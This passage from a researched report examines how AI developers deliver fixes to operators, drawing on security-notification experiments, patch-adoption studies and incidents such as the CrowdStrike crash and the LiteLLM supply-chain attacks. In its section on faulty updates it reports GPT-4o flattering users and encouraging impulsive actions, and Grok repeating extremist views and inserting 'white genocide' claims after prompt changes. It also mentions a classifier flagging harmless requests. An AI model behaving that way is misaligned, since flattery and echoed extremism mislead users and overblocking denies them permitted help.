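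Li and other colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2016 with three kinds of fault: industrial control systems open to the internet, firewalls that left gaps for newer (IPv6) internet addresses, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. They varied who received the message, its length and its language. In the same year, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tested four channels for sending notices about 44,790 websites. Most ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. The other 925 had flaws their owners probably didn't know about.

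*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) compared six styles of email about security problems on more than 24,000 sites. Some sites ran outdated WordPress, and others had accidentally published their Git repository, which holds a site's source code and sometimes its passwords.

| Fault | Notified | Control group | Fixed, notified against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Half of 4,648 contacts | The other half | 39.5% against 26.8% after eight days |
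| Industrial systems, 2016 | 413 contacts, detailed email | 657 contacts | Three times the control rate after two weeks |
| IPv6 firewalls, 2016 | 632 contacts, detailed email | Fixes in the 25 days before the emails | 2.4 times the control rate after two weeks |
| Traffic-flooding servers, 2016 | 777 contacts, detailed email | 1,484 contacts | No significant difference |
| WordPress, 2016 | 35,092 sites | 8,773 sites | 25.8% against 23.3% after a month |
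| Unknown website flaws, 2016 | 740 sites | 185 sites | 12.6% against 2.2% after a month |
| Exposed Git repositories, 2017 | 8,160 sites | 1,561 sites | 24.1% against 13.0% after six weeks |
| WordPress, 2017 | 12,442 sites | 2,373 sites | 16.5% against 14.2% after six weeks |

The rows do not all use the same measure. Li counts a contact as having acted if it fixed at least one machine, which raises his figures. In the 2016 experiment, most contacts that fixed one machine left others unfixed. The result for unknown website flaws is also slightly inflated, because nine of the notified sites used the same faulty script from an outside supplier, who repaired it for all of them at once. Without those nine, the share would be about 11.5%, still far above the control group's.

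Among the website faults, notices made the least difference for WordPress, where a fix was already available and many owners installed it without a warning. During the 2016 experiment, 1,134 of the control sites, which got no notice, updated to a newer version. Stock and colleagues suspect that by 2017 automatic updates had fixed the well-maintained sites, leaving mostly neglected ones.

The 2018 study also tracked where recipients dropped out. One group of emails contained an image that recorded when someone opened the message. For the Git sites in that group, the numbers fell as follows:

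- the researchers notified 1,548 sites;
- someone opened the email at 490 of them;
- 129 of those went on to view the full technical report;
- 96 of those fixed the fault.

Opening the email may have been enough to prompt some people to fix the fault, since 24% of those who never viewed the report did so, compared with 13% of the control group. For WordPress, only a third of those who opened the email and viewed the report fixed the fault.

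These emails came from strangers, whereas an AI developer writes to its own customers at addresses they supplied, so its messages should reach more of them. That advantage helps less once a message has been opened, since many of the WordPress owners read a clear report about their own site and still did nothing.

### Which details of the message mattered

The recipient mattered most in Li's 2016 experiment. Two days after the firewall notices went out, 9.8% of the contacts who got a detailed email directly had made a repair. The share was 3.1% when the researchers went through national computer emergency response teams, which pass on security warnings, and 1.4% when they asked the US team to distribute the warnings. Li suspects that the US team passed nothing on. But in Stock and colleagues' 2016 study, intermediaries did about as well as direct emails for WordPress. Intermediaries can evidently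 work, but the sender depends on their diligence. Developers whose models run on another company's cloud depend on that company in the same way.

Wording and format made less difference. Detailed emails did better than short ones at first, but the difference was not statistically significant and shrank over time. Translated messages did worse than English ones in Germany and the Netherlands, perhaps because recipients found it suspicious that an American university wrote to them in their own language. A digital signature proving the sender's identity didn't help. No style of email in the 2018 study clearly beat all the others, and phone calls, letters and social media looked no more promising than email.

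### What people who build on models read

The experiments begin with a fault, but there is also some evidence on how people look for AI safety information before one appears. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on pre-trained models, as the hospital software company does. The researchers analysed 16 interviews, surveyed 86 people through an online panel, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

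Only five of the 16 interviewees mentioned reading up on a model's safety, such as in research papers or benchmark results. Three mentioned examining the data behind a model. Eight said they relied on companies to follow good safety practice, often because they trusted a company's reputation. The researchers counted what interviewees brought up, so more of them may have checked. Even so, a developer can't assume that operators have read its model card.

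Those who do look often find the documentation inadequate. In the survey, 84% agreed that poor documentation makes it harder to deal with safety, and 86% saw a gap in technical knowledge. Poor documentation and staff shortages tied as the greatest difficulty, each scoring 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee complained that published benchmarks often don't match a project's field. The hospital software company would have this problem if a card reported good results on medical exams but didn't mention children's doses.

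Vague rules also cause problems. Another interviewee had to follow a rule that banned "untrusted" outside software libraries but didn't define "untrusted", so staff sometimes decided for themselves which libraries it covered. The same could happen with a usage policy that bans "high-risk medical advice" without specifying whether that includes dose calculations.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether people act on safety notices. They relied on what people said about their own work, and only about one project in ten was safety-critical. The incidents suggest that warnings about unsuitable uses need more attention than they get. Irresponsible or unintended use, including trusting the output too much, contributed to 30.9% of cases, but survey participants rated it the least important of eight concerns.

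### Why recipients do nothing

*Make notifications great again* lists several ways a notice can fail: the sender may not find the right recipient, and the recipient may distrust, overlook, ignore or misunderstand it. The right fix depends on which of these problems caused the failure.

Many notices never reach anyone who could act. In 2016, every email sent to the standard addresses bounced for half the WordPress sites. In the first round of the later study, 85% of emails to "security@" addresses bounced. Spam filters probably stopped many more, since recipients opened the message at only 10% of sites that used Google for email, compared with 45% of sites that used Microsoft. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding contacts at scale as a hard problem.

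Asking operators to register a contact in advance seems to help. Li also used Google's records from 2014 and 2015 to study 760,935 website hijackings. When Google contacted the site's manager directly, the chance of a clean-up was above 75%, compared with 43.4% for sites that got only a warning label in search results. The study had no true control group, and people who register for Google's alerts may already be more careful. For the hospital assistant, the registered contact should include whoever is responsible for clinical safety as well as the engineer who pays the cloud bill.

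An acknowledgement might show that a notice had reached the right person. The 2018 study tested a similar step, a friendly email that gave no details and asked who handled security. Its recipients viewed the full report slightly more often than the other groups did, but they fixed only 20.4% of the Git sites, the lowest share for any email style. Some people who would have acted on a complete first message may not have completed the extra exchange. In the Heartbleed experiment, contacts who replied personally patched fastest, but they may simply have been the most attentive. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer required customers to confirm that they had read a warning.

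Other recipients read the notice but don't know how to make the repair. Google showed site managers examples of the attackers' code and checked each site again when its manager reported it clean. About 80% of those who asked for a check passed the first time. The rest spent a median of one week on further attempts. Attackers took over 12% of sites again within 30 days, which suggests some managers had removed the visible damage but not the weakness behind it. A developer could similarly send operators a set of dosing questions with correct answers so they could test the repair themselves.

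Operators may also fail to act on a notice because they have received too many. Li found that notices had no effect on the servers used for flooding attacks, whose operators had already received several rounds of warnings. These operators replied about as often as others but rarely fixed anything, and Li suggests that they may have stopped taking such warnings seriously.

Reminders have a limited effect. Two weeks after the first email, the notified Git sites were 7 percentage points ahead of the control group. The lead grew to 11 points after one reminder, but a second reminder added nothing. Li's repeat emails a month after the first also had no effect, although those groups were small. Machine-readable advisories, which Li suggested after Heartbleed, might help more by sparing people warnings that don't apply to them, but none of these experiments tested that.

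Finally, some operators understand the notice but decide the fix isn't worth making. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 WordPress owners who had viewed the report but not fixed the fault. Of the 15 who replied, six thought a fix unnecessary, for example because they planned to leave WordPress. Another reason given was fear that an upgrade would break add-on software. The hospital software company might likewise put off a new model because it would have to repeat weeks of testing. A smaller fix that needed less testing might change that decision, but another email wouldn't.

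The other option is to make ignoring a notice have worse consequences for the operator. In Li's data, owners cleaned up 54.6% of sites when browsers also warned visitors away, compared with 43.4% with the search label alone. The two groups of sites had suffered different kinds of attack, so the browser warning may not explain the whole difference.

The experiments did not measure the effect of deadlines. During the 2016 study, some hosting companies told customers to repair their sites quickly or lose them, but the researchers excluded those sites from the analysis. AI providers set deadlines whenever they announce a model's retirement, and they could compare how quickly customers switch models under shorter and longer notice periods.

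## Does automatic updating shorten the time that operators stay exposed?

Most people who receive a security notice leave the fault in place, so developers may do better to install the fix themselves. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that automatic updates get fixes to most computers sooner. But the last tenth of computers can take most of a year, and hospitals have servers that they can't update automatically. Evidence on AI operators is recent and limited, and comes mainly from people who left their servers open to the internet.

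### Ten programs on 8.4 million computers

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) has the most detailed figures. It uses data from Symantec's consumer antivirus software, which logged the program files on 8.4 million Windows computers between 2008 and 2012. The researchers used these files to identify which versions of ten popular programs each computer had and when a fixed version arrived. They studied 1,593 flaws, grouped into 408 sets because one new version often fixes several flaws.

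Some computers dropped out of the data before they updated, for instance because the owner removed the antivirus software. Treating them all as unpatched forever would exaggerate the delay, so the researchers used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Each computer counts as vulnerable until it updates or disappears from the data.

The median time for half the vulnerable computers to get a fix was 45 days, but this seems to leave out the 22% of flaw groups that never reached the halfway mark during the study. The paper also reports that 54% of groups reached it within 100 days, which is presumably why *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) gives a figure of about 100 days based on the same data.

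Attackers usually had an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, before most vulnerable computers had the fix. Nappa and colleagues could date the first known exploit for 54 flaws. For the median flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the fix by that date. The true share was probably lower, since exploits can circulate for some time before anyone records them.

The ten programs differed greatly:

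| Program | Versions with automatic updates | Days until half the computers had the fix | Days until 90% had it | Flaw groups that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Thunderbird | 3% | 27 | 129 | 35% |
| Firefox | 3% | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 37% | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Safari | 0% | 123 | 651 | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 12% | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Opera | 33% | 228 | Never | 0% |
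| Adobe Flash | 15% | 247 | 689 | 5% |
| QuickTime | 0% | 268 | 997 | 7% |
| Wireshark | 0% | Never | Never | 0% |

Each time is the median for only the flaw groups that reached that mark. Thunderbird and Firefox have shorter times to 90% than Chrome, but those times cover little more than a third of their flaws. Chrome's time covers nearly all of its flaws, and Chrome was the only program that updated itself automatically throughout.

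Even so, Chrome took about eight months to reach 90% in the antivirus data. An earlier study by Dübendorfer and colleagues, which Nappa and colleagues cite, found that 97% of Chrome browsers were on the new version within 21 days. Both results can be right because the earlier study counted browsers that contacted Google's servers, whereas the antivirus data included copies that people had installed and rarely opened.

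### What else differs between the programs

Automatic updates can't explain all of Chrome's lead. Users of Thunderbird and Firefox had to take part in nearly every update, yet half of them had the fix within 27 and 36 days, respectively. Opera took 228 days to reach half of its users, although a third of its versions updated automatically. Other differences between the programs may also matter. People may open an email program every day but a media player only once a month. Adobe Reader installs a new product line beside the old one instead of replacing it, so the vulnerable copy can remain on the disk. Word was the only one of the ten programs whose updates were not all free.

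A fairer test compares versions of the same program from before and after it introduced *silent updates*, which install without asking the user. (These are not the undisclosed changes that Abraham and Bucknall call by the same name.)

| Program | Days until half had the fix, manual updates | Days until half had the fix, silent updates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Reader | 97 | 62 | 36% |
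| Adobe Flash | 158 | 107 | 32% |
| Firefox | 26 | 20 | 23% |
| Average of the ten programs | 41 | 27 | 34% |

Silent updates were faster in each case, but by much less than the gap between Chrome and QuickTime would suggest. The comparison is still rough, because the silent versions are newer and people who had a recent version may have been more careful anyway. Both Reader figures are also far below the 188 days for all Reader users, so the two groups together can't make up the full sample.

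The kind of user mattered at least as much. Half the vulnerable copies had the fix after 18 days on computers with security analysis tools, 24 days on software developers' computers, and 45 days among users in general. A hospital software company employs engineers, so it might install a fix sooner than a home user would, even without automatic delivery.

The effect was larger for Windows itself. Nappa and colleagues cite Gkantsidis and colleagues' study of 300 million Windows Update users. Before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default, fewer than 5% of users had every available patch. Afterwards 90% did, and 80% received each new patch within 24 hours. But the study could count only computers that used the update service, so it missed those whose administrators had switched automatic updates off, as is common in company networks.

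### One flaw in two programs

Automatic updates can also fix one copy of a flaw and miss another on the same computer. In April 2011, researchers discovered attackers exploiting a flaw in Adobe Flash. Adobe Reader had the same flaw because it included a Flash library to play animations in PDFs.

Adobe distributed the fixes for Flash and Reader separately. Flash users began to get theirs three days after the flaw became public, but most didn't install it. On May 25, after a surge of attacks, 86% of the vulnerable copies were still unpatched. A second wave of updates followed and then faded, and fewer than half the vulnerable copies of Flash were patched during the study. The Reader fix came out six days later than the Flash fix, but it reached half the vulnerable computers after 152 days. According to the study, silent updates began in June 2011 for Reader and in March 2012 for Flash, which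 may explain part of the difference.

When two programs share vulnerable code, a user who updates only one can still be attacked through the other. Dumitraș warns in *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching* that such users may wrongly believe they have fixed the problem. He also describes printer drivers that install an outdated copy of Reader so people can read the manual. In the full study, 80 flaws affected code shared by two programs, and the two fixes came a median of 11 days apart, with a maximum of 118.

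A hospital could have the same problem if its doctors used a medicines assistant through a hosted model while its bedside tablets ran a compressed open-weight copy. The developer could fix the hosted model overnight, and managers who read the announcement might wrongly assume that the tablets were safe too.

### How the slowest few affect the average

Suppose that the share of systems without a fix halves every H days. After t days, the share still exposed is

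S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

The mean exposure time is the area under this curve, which is H divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44 H. It is longer than H because some systems go without the update for several times H. The mean is about 65 days using the 45-day figure from Nappa and colleagues, and about 144 days using Lohn and Jackson's 100-day figure. If we assume that automatic delivery reaches half the systems in two days, the mean falls to about 3 days.

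Real updates slow down more than this curve does. If Chrome's unpatched share had kept halving every 15 days, 90% of copies would have had the fix after about 50 days. It actually took 246 days to reach 90% and 447 to reach 95%. A more realistic calculation should therefore include a group of systems that the update misses.

The next table assumes that 5% of systems stay exposed for a full year and the rest follow the curve. If some of the 5% never update, the true means are higher.

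| Days until half the other systems update | Mean exposure if every system updates | Mean exposure if 5% stay exposed for a year | Part of the total due to the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 65 days | 80 days | 23% |
| 15 | 22 days | 39 days | 47% |
| 2 | 3 days | 21 days | 87% |

Cutting delivery time from 45 days to two still reduces mean exposure by about three-quarters, from 80 days to 21. But at that speed, nearly all the remaining exposure comes from systems the updater misses. Halving delivery time again, to one day, would lower the mean only to about 20 days, while reducing the missed share from 5% to 1% would lower it to between six and seven. A developer with a fast updater should therefore focus on finding the tablets that have stopped reporting.

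Without automatic updates, the share of systems that miss an update can be much larger than 5%. Network operators use a system called RPKI to check whether a network is entitled to the internet addresses it claims. They have to install new versions of the checking software themselves. *RPKI* (2024) reports that 41.2% of installations worldwide had at least one severe flaw that had been public for over a year. The study had no comparison group with automatic updates, so it doesn't show how much automation would help.

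Lohn and Jackson use a similar curve but also account for attackers. They consider flaws that become public before a fix exists, which are about 22% of flaws. In their model, the share of systems that attackers can exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Installing patches five times faster reduces the danger more than writing them instantly, because writing the patch is usually the shorter part of the delay. They warn that the model is too simple for precise forecasts.

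### Where automation stops in a hospital network

The antivirus data came mainly from consumers' computers, but a hospital has to coordinate updates with the people who depend on its machines. For *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 people from an Australian state health agency and two IT contractors. Of a typical 1,800 servers, about 1,200 received their patches automatically. Another 200 needed someone to log in and watch the process, and staff patched the remaining 400 by hand.

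Some of those servers did work that nobody could interrupt without asking first. Others ran old software that didn't restart properly. The teams aimed to patch 99% of their servers, and the last 1% usually never got the update.

Much of the work around each patch was also manual. Software downloaded patches and scanned for missing ones, but staff learned about new releases from suppliers' calls, mailing lists and online forums. They read the release notes to find out what they had to change before installing a patch. One patching lead exported the details of 1,800 servers into a 27-column spreadsheet every month to work out when each one could restart.

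Security patching can take longer than an organisation's own time limits allow. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) draws on more than four years of records from an Australian state health agency and the company that patched its 1,500 servers, and on observation of 66 of their meetings. Of 232 completed tasks, 132 had overrun the agency's time limits and 57 had not. The researchers excluded the other 43, for example because they were duplicates or had no end date. The records list tasks that the teams tracked and discussed, so difficult patches may be overrepresented.

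More than half of the delays (54%) occurred during installation. The longest delays, averaging 3.6 months, occurred in testing and in deciding which flaws to fix first. Most delays had several causes, and poor coordination was the most common. Hospitals were slow to approve restarts, emails got lost, and teams didn't know who was responsible for the next step. One task, replacing outdated versions of Internet Explorer, was supposed to take a week but took eleven months, and at one stage it required a team to approve a price quote.

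An automatic installer would not have removed many of these delays, because it can't approve a quote or decide when an intensive care unit can do without its records. A developer that changes a classifier on its own servers avoids most of these delays, because the hospital has nothing to restart. If the assistant runs on a server inside the hospital, the update may have to wait for a maintenance window like any other software update.

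### AI servers and agents in 2025 and 2026

The best recent data on AI systems that people run themselves concern Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer or a rented server. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama servers that anyone could reach. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, about 16,000 of which were active on the last day.

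The researchers checked five known security flaws. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of addresses running a version older than the fix upgraded in place. The servers as a group became safer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with different versions.

The share of operators who never update may be lower than 97%. Half the addresses were visible on no more than five days, and 26.4% on only one, so the researchers had little time to see an upgrade. An operator may also have updated a server and moved it behind a firewall, where the scan could no longer find it. And people who leave a server open to the whole internet without a password are probably less careful than a hospital software company. The upgrade rate among the roughly 10% of addresses visible on at least 90 days would be a better guide to how operators behave.

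OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own devices and control through messaging apps. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. Attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them, about 3%, by known methods. The figures don't show how many of those were outdated, since a wrong setting can also leave an agent open to attack.

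*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, or about six a day. In the last twelve days of February, 150 appeared while developers were still adding the fixes for the previous 73. A team that met every two weeks to discuss patches, as the Australian health agency and its contractor did, would have had nearly 90 new advisories to review at each meeting. At that rate, an operator that wants to approve every fix separately will almost certainly fall behind.

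Delays may also become more dangerous. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will help attackers write exploits very quickly once a flaw and its patch are public. It advises organisations to set a target time for installing critical patches on all affected machines and measure how close they come to meeting it. A target for every machine is more useful than a median installation time, which could be short even if the tablets in one ward never updated.

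### How far this carries over to AI operators

We know of no controlled study that compares similar AI operators who received the same fix, some automatically and others by choosing to install it. Any estimate of the benefit therefore has to rely on evidence from other software, and it will depend on where the model runs.

A new classifier on the developer's own servers should take effect for everyone sooner than Chrome's updates did. The last tenth of Chrome copies to update were on other people's computers, whereas a hosted service has no forgotten copies. No customer waited months for Anthropic's 2025 server repair. If several companies host the same model, though, a fix can reach their customers on different dates, as fixes for Flash and Reader did.

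If the fix is a new model version and the operator has pinned the old one, the hospital assistant is more like the programs that need manual updates, at least until the developer retires the old version.

The patching studies apply most directly to client libraries and to the software that serves a model on an operator's own machines, because these are ordinary programs with the usual kinds of security flaws. The studies apply less well to new weights, which an operator may have to fine-tune and test again before using, so the delays could easily be longer than for a browser.

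The dosing fault also differs from a security flaw in that it can do harm without an attacker. It can hurt a child an hour after its discovery if a nurse asks a question that triggers it, so the first days count for more. An unused tablet computer cannot cause a wrong dose, whereas an unused copy of Reader is dangerous because an attacker may be able to open it. For faults like the dosing one, developers should count the questions that still go to the flawed version as well as the devices that run it.

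Vehicle recalls might be a closer comparison than browsers, since manufacturers can fix some faults over the air while others require a visit to a workshop. But a higher completion rate for over-the-air repairs would not by itself show that the delivery method caused the difference, because cars that can receive updates tend to be newer and their owners are probably easier to trace. A fair test would compare cars of the same age with faults of similar severity.

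Automatic delivery shortens exposure much less when the update is guidance, because somebody has to read it. Staff at the Australian health agency still had to find and read the news about patches, although two-thirds of the servers received them automatically. The hospital software company could build some advice into its software, for example by having the assistant withhold a child's dose until a pharmacist confirms it. An update could bring that check to every ward at once, though a busy pharmacist might still click "confirm" without looking.

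## When do automatic updates cause harm?

With automatic delivery, a hospital can receive a repair before anyone there has heard of the fault, but it can also receive a bad update before anyone there knows about it. A developer may send a faulty update, or someone may send one without permission. Even a sound update can break an operator's product if the operator designed it around the model's old behaviour.

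### Faulty updates

On July 19, 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor, which checks each computer for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sends out descriptions of new attack techniques separately, as data files, because they are urgent. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the faulty file was one of these data files. CrowdStrike sent it out without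 the staged release, and customers who had chosen an older sensor could still receive it.

The underlying error dated from February, when CrowdStrike released a sensor that could match activity against descriptions with 21 fields, but whose code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests and the first descriptions all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the descriptions released on July 19 required a specific value there. The program that checks new files assumed the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved the description. On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

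CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that connected later but did not fix those that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by July 29.

A faulty model update can be much harder to spot. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

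OpenAI had tested the update, including with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the good results. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

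The update went to ChatGPT, so this case is better evidence of how a developer's checks can fail than of damage to operators. But if the hospital assistant ran on a model with the same flaw, it might agree with a nurse who suggested the wrong dose.

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released a faulty update to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the code change restored old instructions, including one to follow the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. With that instruction in place, Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts during the 16 hours the update was live.

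### Unauthorised updates

Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a baseball player and a picture of a dog. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company reversed the change and said the person had got around its review process.

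xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for changing the prompt to stop Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI didn't name the person behind the May change, so outsiders have only the company's word that nobody in charge approved it.

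After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check them, but not the rest of the system. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder even after xAI had removed the February instructions.

Attackers from outside a company can also distribute malicious code through its update channel. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a code library that lets an operator's program call many developers' models through one interface. LiteLLM is a valuable target because operators often give it their access keys for all of those models.

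The March attack began with a break-in at Aqua, the company behind a security scanner called Trivy. Aqua replaced its passwords and keys, but not all at once, so the attackers may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). They then put malicious code into Trivy, which LiteLLM used to check its own software before release. On March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

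LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) says the block came almost three hours after the upload. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say only that the files had been permanently removed by 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. Even the shortest period was long enough for a large theft. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

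According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the attackers added their code only to the packages on PyPI, so operators who read LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing wrong. Operators who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image kept its components at fixed versions.

An attack in October also affected LiteLLM's container images. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how an attacker used three LiteLLM engineers' accounts, one to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records. The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. For about two and a half hours, anyone who downloaded the container image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" also got it, because these labels,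 like model aliases, can be moved to a new version.

LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw. Two days after the attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced it to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May.

Requiring a second person's approval didn't help, because the attacker controlled that person's account. A signature from LiteLLM's release system would not have helped either, because the attacker controlled that system too. Checking where the code came from might have worked, because the container image's build records listed the source repository as "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", the real one.

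Going back to a safe version removes the malicious code but doesn't recover stolen keys. The hospital software company would have to replace every password and key that the code could have reached, including those for its patient database.

### Sound updates that break a product

Suppose the developer retrains its model to correct the children's doses. The old model answered with a bare number, such as "120 mg". The new one writes, "For a child weighing 8 kg, give 120 mg." This is a better answer, but the hospital software company's program displays the first number it finds as the dose, so the nurse now sees "8".

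*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided early evidence that a model's behaviour can shift this much. Cesarano and Monperrus cite its finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. If a model can't do the arithmetic and switches its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime", it will score far lower on a list of primes even though it is no worse at mathematics.

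The models in that study are long out of date, but the distinction still matters when an operator has to repair its product. If the new model can do the task but answers differently, a new prompt may fix the problem. If it has lost the ability, the operator needs another model. The product stays broken while the operator works out which has happened.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that models can still drift in this way between releases even as they improve overall. They want operators to repeat their tests across updates and report how much behaviour has changed. They provide no such measurements themselves, so their paper doesn't show how often a new version breaks a working product.

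Any retraining may have side effects. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which further training in one field changed a model's answers in others. Retraining an assistant on children's drug doses could therefore change its answers about allergies, and the developer may not think to test those.

### Remedies and what they cost

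A *staged rollout* limits how many operators a bad update can reach. CrowdStrike now sends new data files to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups. After each step, it waits to study reports from the computers and withdraws the file if it finds a problem. This would probably have stopped the 2024 failure early, because crashes are easy to detect.

Releasing an update in stages delays the fix for most operators and puts most of the risk on the first group. A hospital that updates last avoids much of that risk but keeps the dosing fault longest. Staging is less useful against rare errors. If a new model gives one dangerous answer in 10,000, a first group that asks 5,000 questions has only about a 39% chance of seeing one, and someone still has to recognise it. Staging also fails when the developer measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it relied on the reactions of users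 who enjoyed the model's flattery.

*Automatic rollback* restores the old version when an update fails, as Mender's updater does for a voice assistant. It requires a computer that can still run the rollback, which many of CrowdStrike's customers no longer had. It also undoes the update's fixes. If one update corrected the children's doses but made the model sycophantic, a rollback would bring back the wrong doses. A temporary measure like OpenAI's change to the system prompt could reduce the sycophancy and keep the corrected doses.

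*Advance notice* has little downside for the developer if the update isn't urgent. OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it has since promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. An operator that knows the date can have someone check the answers that day. When a fix is urgent, though, waiting out a notice period prolongs exposure to the fault, and announcing a security flaw early can help attackers find it. The developer could correct the dosing fault first and send the notice within the hour.

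Operators could also be allowed to postpone an update for a short time. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where its data files take effect. Waiting a day before installing each new release would have protected operators from the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were all blocked or withdrawn within about three hours.

But that operator would have depended on others who didn't wait. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, reported the malicious code in March after it severely disrupted his computer. If everyone waits a day, such a discovery may also come a day later. Waiting also leaves known faults unfixed, and people forget about updates they have postponed. Installing postponed updates automatically after a few days would reduce that risk.

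Operators can find many problems themselves by running *regression tests*, such as repeating the dosing questions on each new version. The hospital software company would need to ask each question several times, because answers vary, and check that its program still displays the right number. These tests prevent harm only if the company can run them before its customers use the new version.

Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to check for. CrowdStrike had twelve automated test cases for the feature that failed, but all of them used a wildcard in the field that caused the crash, so none checked a specific value there. Similarly, an operator who tests an updated model with questions about common medicines could miss errors in its answers about rare ones.

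Running the full set of tests every hour to catch unexpected changes would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues propose a much cheaper check. It sends a model a single letter and examines the probabilities the model assigns to possible first pieces of its reply. Checking one model hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The check can show that a model has changed but not whether the change is harmful, so an operator could use it to decide when to run the full tests. It works only with services that reveal these probabilities. Of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 23% did so.

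Finally, developers can *ship safety fixes apart from new features*. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, so an operator that wanted one would have had to accept them all. A separate fix is easier to test, and the developer can make it compulsory while letting operators postpone the rest. This takes more work, however, because the developer must repair old versions as well as the newest one. After the crash, for example, CrowdStrike prepared a correction for every Windows sensor version since the one released in February.

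A fix made by retraining a model is harder to isolate than one made with a separate classifier, because retraining can change unrelated answers. But a classifier can still disrupt ordinary work, as programmers found when the new classifier for Claude Fable 5 flagged harmless requests.

### A break-even example

Whether automatic delivery is worth the risk depends on how much harm it prevents and how much damage faulty updates do. A simple calculation can compare the two. All the inputs here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

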